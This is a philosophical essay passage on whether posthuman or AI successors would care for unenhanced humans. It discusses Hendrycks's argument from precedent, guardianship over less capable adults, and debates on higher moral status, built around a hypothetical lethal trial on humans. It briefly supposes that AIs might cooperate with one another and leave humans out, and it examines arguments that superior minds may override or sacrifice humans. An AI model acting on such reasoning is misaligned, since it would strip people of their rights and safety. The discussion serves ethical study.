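The successors could have another reason to look after humans, even if they felt nothing for them. Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), describes a rule he attributes to the mathematician Good, which he paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge remembered hearing the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had published it. He loved the idea, but said that most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. Those who follow the rule help inferiors who are too weak to repay them, and do nothing for the superiors whose good treatment they hope for.

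The Roman philosopher Seneca gave almost the same advice nineteen centuries earlier, in the letter *On Master and Slave*, but he gave masters a self-interested reason to follow it, which was that they might one day have masters themselves. Massacres and upheaval had ruined many well-born Romans, leaving one a shepherd and another the caretaker of a cottage.

Posthumans might well expect others to overtake them, even though they would not expect to become unenhanced humans. *Eigenism* applies the argument to this case. Hendrycks points out that today's most advanced AI will eventually be out of date. If it discards weaker partners, it supports a rule under which its own successors may discard it. He imagines successive generations building up a common stock of medicine, computing power and archives, which they use to look after members who have fallen behind or died. Each generation contributes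 while it is strong because it will need help later.

A generation that took no part would lose what Hendrycks calls standing. Later generations would give it less help, or leave it in the archive instead of reviving it. He thinks this threat is believable because later generations would give up nothing by carrying it out. Resources will always be scarce, and leaving a destructive mind switched off saves some.

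The argument can be written as a simple condition. Looking after humans costs a generation c now. If the next generation follows its example, which has probability p, the first generation later gets good treatment worth b. Setting the example pays only if

p × b > c

Suppose a civilisation would give up 1 unit to look after humans, and would gain 40 units if its own successors looked after it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they follow its example, it can expect to gain 4 units for the 1 it gives up, so even a selfish civilisation should look after humans. But if the humans live on land that the civilisation badly wants, and leaving them there means giving up 10 units, the expected gain is still only 4, so a selfish civilisation would take the land.

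The condition is also too generous, because p should include only the difference that the example makes. Successors might have had a 60 per cent chance of behaving well anyway, and the example might raise this to 61 per cent. The example would then be worth only 0.4 units, and even the less demanding kindness in the first case would not be worthwhile. Children learn from many things besides how their parents treat their grandparents.

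Much depends on what each generation expects of the next. If everyone believes that a generation has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the rule after seeing it kept, and no chance after seeing it broken, the example is worth 36 units and almost any generation will set it. If everyone puts the first chance at 1 per cent, the example is worth 0.4 units and nobody will bother. Either belief could be self-fulfilling for a very long time. So one generation that broke the rule and got away with it could do lasting damage, even if most of its members regretted it.

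An end to progress would also threaten the rule. A generation that believed minds could not improve any further would have no superiors to fear, and so nothing to gain by setting an example. If everybody could see which generation would be the last, the one before it would know that its successors had no selfish reason to be kind, and so would have no reason to set an example either. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation. This reasoning fails if nobody knows when progress will stop, since each generation then has some chance of being overtaken. But a posthuman that could keep upgrading itself to match the newest minds might still think the chance too small to worry about.

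### Who counts as a predecessor

In his 2023 paper, Hendrycks was much less hopeful about help in return for help. He argued that AIs would have a reason to cooperate with humans only while humans could do something for them, and that afterwards AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. The argument from precedent seems to avoid this problem, because the reward comes from later successors and humans don't need to supply anything. However, the successors must still regard humans as the kind of predecessor the rule covers.

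People have often followed such rules only within a limited group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* notes that the rule of treating others as one would like to be treated had a very limited social scope in the cultures where it began. Seneca gave humane advice about how to treat slaves, but he wasn't arguing against slavery itself, according to lecture slides from Boğaziçi University. A Roman who followed his advice all his life could therefore still leave his slaves to his son.

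Hendrycks's 2023 paper gives another example, from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to design a fair society without knowing their place in it. People who try this imagine that they might be poor or belong to a minority, but rarely that they might be a cow. Posthumans who designed rules for the treatment of outdated minds might likewise imagine being outdated posthumans and never think of humans.

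A civilisation could also gain by abandoning humans. The civilisation that spends 1 unit on humans could save that unit and still look after its own retired members. Its successors' care is worth 40 units, so it would lose overall only if abandoning humans reduced its chance of getting that care by more than 2.5 percentage points. Later generations would still see that it had been good to its own elders, which is the example it most wants them to follow.

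In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks replies that anyone who discards a weak partner shows others what to expect once they become weak too. This would be true of someone who abandoned an old friend, but a company that scraps its old computers doesn't alarm its pensioners, because nobody thinks of the computers as former colleagues. Hendrycks also says that future generations may inspect the records of earlier ones, or simulate them to see how they behave, so no generation could be sure it was unobserved. But such scrutiny would help humans only if those judging a generation cared how it had treated humans.

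His own theory gives them a reason not to care very much about humans. He recommends it partly because its followers would compete well by not wasting resources on enemies, free riders or "moral strangers". By the hundredth generation, unenhanced humans might well be moral strangers. He warns in an earlier paper that competition between groups can reduce concern for outsiders, and gives the example of chimpanzees, which are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards others.

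If the first generations had publicly promised to treat humans as members of the common scheme, later generations would find it harder to leave them out quietly, because breaking that promise could weaken trust in other promises. Hanson made this argument about contracts between generations. Slightly enhanced people, as long as any remained, would also have reason to keep humans in, because they would be the next weakest members.

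## Could benevolent posthumans still override human choices and interests?

Even if posthumans sincerely cared about humans for a hundred generations, they might still make humans' decisions for them. Loving parents do this when they choose their small children's food, school and bedtime, or hold them down for vaccinations. Posthumans might also sacrifice a few humans, with real regret, to save a larger number of posthumans. Some philosophers have argued that posthumans could be morally entitled to do such things.

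### Guardians for ordinary adults

Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes a chapter by the philosopher Daniel Wikler about how people become incompetent. Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities don't seem slow to themselves on some farms, but do when they move to the city. Their minds haven't changed, but the majority has arranged city life to suit itself, perhaps with contracts to read and forms to fill in, and people who can't cope need supervision. Others then take away some of their rights to protect them. Humane governments leave them as much free choice as they safely can, but Wikler says nobody supposes that everyone has a natural right to self-determination that forbids every arrangement that disadvantages less talented people.

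If most people enhanced their intelligence, they would presumably arrange society to suit themselves. An ordinary adult might then be unable to understand a loan agreement or weigh the risks of a new drug. Wikler asks whether the enhanced would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes." He suspects that readers who object may do so only because they would lose their own rights. Hanson thinks this is a good test for anyone who believes that superior minds justify ruling other people's lives.

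*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends a liberal argument against Wikler. It accepts that classical liberalism, which gives great weight to individual freedom, lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good. So the dispute is about whether ordinary adults would become incompetent.

Benevolent posthumans clearly would override human choices if competence depended on how people compared with the majority. Suppose a law appointed guardians for anyone who scored at least 30 points below average on an IQ test. Today it would cover about 2 per cent of people. If enhancement raised the average by 30 points, the same law would cover about half of unenhanced people.

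But competence may be a threshold, so that a person needs enough ability for a task and gains no further rights by having more. A driver doesn't fail an eye test because other people's eyesight has improved. Similarly, a woman who understands what an operation involves, and what will probably happen without it, is competent to refuse it, and would remain so if everyone around her became far more intelligent.

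This is a good reply to a purely relative standard, but it doesn't fully answer Wikler, because the ability a task requires depends on the surroundings. If everyone else drove at 300 miles an hour, a driver would need better eyesight to be safe. In Wikler's example, people who move to the city get into trouble because city life demands more of them, and a threshold wouldn't change that. Unenhanced humans would therefore need the enhanced to keep some parts of life simple enough for them to manage. Asking for this isn't absurd, since societies already build ramps and write leaflets in plain language. An enhanced majority could, for example, offer simple contracts that limit how much anyone could lose.

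Posthumans could also advise humans without deciding for them. Most people can't check their doctor's or lawyer's reasoning, but they can refuse the advice or find someone else. An unenhanced woman with a posthuman adviser could keep the same right, even when using it would be a mistake. But if a benevolent adviser could see that she was about to lose her savings, it would have the same reason to step in as a parent whose child is about to touch a hot stove.

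Political rights would be harder to defend in this way, because a voter's mistakes also affect other people. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015), by the philosopher Thomas Douglas, considers whether greatly enhanced people might rightly set up political institutions that ordinary humans couldn't take part in, much as adults exclude children. He thinks harms of this general kind provide stronger reasons against enhancement than critics usually give, though not obviously decisive ones.

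Guardianship has one limit that matters a great deal for human safety, which is that a guardian is supposed to act for the good of the person in her care. She may make him take medicine he needs, but she may not enter him in a lethal experiment to cure strangers. Posthumans would need a different argument to justify sacrificing humans in that way.

### Would posthumans count for more?

One such argument is that posthumans would have a higher moral status than humans, so their interests would count for more in their own right. Moral status is different from character. On most views, a kind person and a cruel one have the same moral status, and a treatment that made the cruel person kinder wouldn't change theirs.

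Allen Buchanan (2009) doubts that enhancement could raise anyone's moral status above that of a person. He draws on a Kantian account in which persons are beings who can act on reasons and hold one another accountable. Anyone who can do this at all is a person, and doing it better doesn't give someone a higher status. People already differ widely in how well they reason, but we don't give better reasoners stronger rights. On this view, a posthuman would be an enhanced person, with more of what Bostrom calls dignity as excellence but no stronger claim to basic respect. Buchanan also finds it hard to imagine what a threshold for a status above personhood would require, though he accepts that this doesn't prove there couldn't be one.

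Suppose a disease is about to kill 9,500 posthumans. A new treatment would save them all, but researchers can test it only on unenhanced humans. They need a hundred people and expect ten to die, but nobody volunteers. Because the posthumans are benevolent, they would choose the hundred by a fair lottery, make them comfortable and mourn those who died.

If Buchanan is right, the posthumans may do to these humans only what they may do to unwilling members of their own kind. Under today's rules on medical research, doctors may not force people into a lethal trial, even when the treatment might save thousands. If those rules are right, it would also be wrong to force these humans into this trial, however sad the posthumans felt about the patients they couldn't save.

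### McMahan's comparison with animals

Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, points out that most people don't believe anyone is completely inviolable, in the sense that it would always be wrong to sacrifice them for others. Most people think it would be permissible to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to prevent a very large number of others from being killed. Violability is therefore a matter of degree, and McMahan argues that some beings could be less violable than we are.

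He imagines supra-persons, whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. They live longer than we do and are capable of much greater well-being. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that we may kill one innocent person only if doing so saves about a thousand others. He then finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons might justify killing one ordinary person. Killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

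The trial would save 950 posthumans for each human it killed, so it would be wrong if the limit were 1,000 but allowed if the limit were 900. These numbers are only illustrations. McMahan's example also concerns saving people from murder, and the limit for saving people from a disease might be much higher. Still, a fairly small difference in status could decide whether the ten humans lived.

McMahan takes higher status seriously because of how people treat animals. Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult. Yet nobody suggests killing a human being whose mental capacities are no higher than the chimpanzee's. McMahan thinks no one has reconciled these beliefs. If the difference in mental capacity makes it permissible to kill the chimpanzee, posthumans could give the same reason for killing humans. They might also be able to appeal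 to species, if that is what matters, because they might belong to a different one.

It would be convenient for humans if there were only one important dividing line in moral status, with animals below it and humans equal to any beings who came later. McMahan calls this view "too congenial to be true" and suspects that self-interest motivates it. Humans could answer him by giving up the belief that they may kill chimpanzees for their organs, since they would then be asking posthumans to follow a rule they followed themselves.

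McMahan partly agrees with Buchanan. He suspects that merely having more of the capacities that persons already have would not raise a being's status. A higher status would probably need a new kind of capacity, just as self-consciousness was new when it developed from simpler animal abilities. He suggests, for example, the ability to experience another individual's mental states while also reflecting on them from one's own point of view. Pearce would like to engineer something similar. This ability could threaten humans, but it could also help them, because a posthuman who had it would know exactly what the people in the trial were going through. McMahan concedes that his speculations about supra-persons prove nothing.

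### Agar's supreme opportunities

Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than humans, are possible and even likely, and that it would be wrong to risk creating them. A posthuman need not be a post-person, because it could greatly exceed human abilities and still have the same moral status as a human.

He answers Buchanan by distinguishing strong thresholds, beyond which no improvement makes a difference, from weak ones, beyond which only a large enough improvement does. A language school that sorts its students into three classes uses weak thresholds. Students in the intermediate class may differ a good deal in their Spanish, but one who improves enough will move up to the advanced class. Personhood might be like the intermediate class, with all present humans in it.

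Agar also offers an explanation for why nobody can describe the class above persons. If a certain kind of reasoning gives post-persons their status, anyone who really understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would therefore be a post-person too. In the same way, someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic, should be able to write out the main steps of the proof. Agar accepts that our failure to describe a higher status is equally compatible with there being none. His argument that a higher status exists is based on the short list of rocks, animals and persons that Mihailov and Dragomir criticised.

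In his warning about the consequences, Agar assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power and would treat humans exactly as they deserved. The danger is that humans might deserve less protection than they have now. McMahan discusses emergencies, in which killing someone prevents a disaster. Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which killing someone brings a large benefit. Humans sacrifice animals, though not one another, for such benefits, and these opportunities are much more common than emergencies.

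His own example is medical research. People experiment on monkeys because monkeys resemble them, and posthumans descended from humans might find humans useful for the same reason. So post-persons might be entitled to run the trial even if the disease caused only chronic pain. Humans would also be unlikely to benefit much from the research. When research on monkeys leads to an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease, no hospital puts a sick monkey ahead of a human patient. Similarly, a human with the same illness as the 9,500 posthumans might have to wait until all of them had recovered.

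On Agar's view, the ten humans who died would have a complaint against whoever created beings with such strong claims on others, but not against the post-persons themselves, who would have acted rightly. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that people should avoid creating them, even if the bad consequences are only moderately probable.

Agar's argument depends on why persons have their present protection. They would keep it if they have it because they can act on reasons, since the arrival of post-persons wouldn't take that ability away, but they would lose it if they have it because no other beings have a higher status. Agar prefers the second explanation because in other cases it seems permissible to sacrifice beings of lower status for those above them, as when people feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys. The carrot example gives his view little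 support, since nothing can harm a carrot in a way that matters to it. The monkey example is more relevant, but anyone who thinks those experiments are wrong has no reason to accept the conclusion Agar draws from them.

### Whether the harm counts against enhancement

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but disputes Agar's conclusion that creating them would be wrong. He calls the harm to humans a "meta-harm", because they would become more liable to permissible harm even if no one ever harmed them.

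Agar infers that humans would get little in return because monkeys get little from us. Douglas replies that people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, so the better comparison is with how monkeys would fare if people treated them only as morality allowed. If morality required generous compensation, monkeys might be no worse off than in a world without people, and humans might likewise be no worse off than in a world without post-persons.

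Whether humans would be better off on average depends partly on how often such trials happen. Suppose there are a million unenhanced humans who would otherwise live to eighty, and one trial a year kills ten of them at random. The trials would shorten the average life by about twelve days. If posthuman medicine also gave every human an extra year, humans would be better off on average than if posthumans had never existed. With a hundred such trials a year, however, the average loss would be about three years, which would outweigh the extra year. Even if the average rose, most of the people killed in the trials would have lived longer in a world without posthumans.

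Douglas adds that creating post-persons could be right even if it left humans worse off overall. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world that has every other kind of animal. Persons would make the other animals' lives worse but would often have rich lives, and he doesn't think creating them would be clearly wrong. Post-persons' lives might likewise be good enough to outweigh the harm to humans. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) makes the related objection that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons.

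*Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (Douglas, 2013) argues that Buchanan's reply to these worries fails, but offers a different one. Enhancement might make ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm without making the overall distribution of immunity worse. For example, if half of humanity became post-persons, the unenhanced half might lose some protection while the enhanced half gained some.

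Douglas asks whether it would be permissible to create post-persons. Even if he is entirely right, the lottery could still choose your daughter. People deciding whether to rely on posthumans need to know what posthumans would do to their families, which is a separate question from whether creating posthumans was justified.

*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* suggests that enhancement might lower moral status, because status may depend on vulnerability. If the 9,500 posthumans had backups of their minds, they might lose only a few days' memories when they died. Humans, who can die only once, would then have the stronger claim to protection. Unenhanced humans have an obvious interest in accepting this argument, as posthumans do in rejecting it.

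### Why equal status might not protect humans

Posthumans could also reject the idea of ranks and still run the trial. Suppose they gave every year of life the same weight, whoever lived it. If each of the ten humans who died lost forty years, a total of 400 years would be lost. If each posthuman patient stood to gain a thousand years, saving just one would justify the trial, and saving all 9,500 would add 9.5 million years.

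These posthumans would not be selfish or prejudiced, and might be as impartial as the minds Pearce hopes for. But beings that live longer and can enjoy more will usually have more to gain, so adding up everyone's benefits impartially will usually favour them. Humans would be safer with posthumans who believed that each person had rights that greater benefits to others couldn't override. Buchanan's view includes such rights, but equal concern for everyone's welfare does not by itself imply them.

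### Having a higher status and claiming one

Philosophers have mostly asked whether posthumans would have a higher moral status than humans. For human safety, it matters more whether posthumans would believe they had one, because they would act on that belief. Posthumans who thought everyone was equal would have no status-based reason to force humans into the trial, even if their own status were in fact higher. But if they wrongly believed they ranked above humans, ten people might die because of that mistake.

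Human history includes many mistakes of this kind. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, recall that free people in many slave-owning societies thought enslaved people had a lower moral status. Aristotle argued that some people were natural slaves, who lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight and needed masters to direct them. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, defenders of slavery relied on unsupported theories about race. Clarke and Savulescu are convinced that all ordinary adults had equal moral status throughout, though they think some future being could have higher status.

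Aristotle's argument resembles a harsher version of Wikler's, but critics could answer Aristotle by pointing out that enslaved people could plan and deliberate as well as anyone else. Humans couldn't give posthumans the same answer, because posthumans really would reason better. Any mistake would be in what they inferred from that, and it would be harder to expose because no test of ability would reveal it.

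Agar thinks that humans should defer to the sincere judgements of cognitively superior beings about moral status. He compares this to accepting mathematicians' word that 0.999 recurring equals 1, even though the equality still seems absurd to him. But posthumans would gain experimental subjects if we believed them, whereas mathematicians gain nothing. Sincerity isn't much protection either, since many slave owners probably sincerely believed that the people they enslaved had lower moral status. McMahan suspects humans of self-interest when they deny that any being could have a higher moral status than theirs, and posthumans who claimed that higher status would deserve the same suspicion.

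Even a modest bias could make such claims unreliable. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that posthumans have a higher status. Suppose also that they would be 90 per cent likely to claim it if they had it, and 50 per cent likely to claim it if they didn't, because the idea flatters them. More than half of such claims would then be false.

Humans might be unable to tell which claims were true. Agar says beings of lower status might notice that they suffered more than others but not understand the justification. They would notice the same thing if there were none. The hundred people in the trial could see that the lottery included only humans, and might hear an explanation they couldn't follow.

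Humans would be safer with posthumans who were unsure whether they ranked above them. Posthumans who put the chance at 60 per cent might still refuse to run the trial, because if they were wrong they would have killed ten of their equals. Their benevolence could help here, since people who care about someone usually want to be very sure before they harm her, but it would also give them a strong reason to stop doubting while 9,500 patients were dying.
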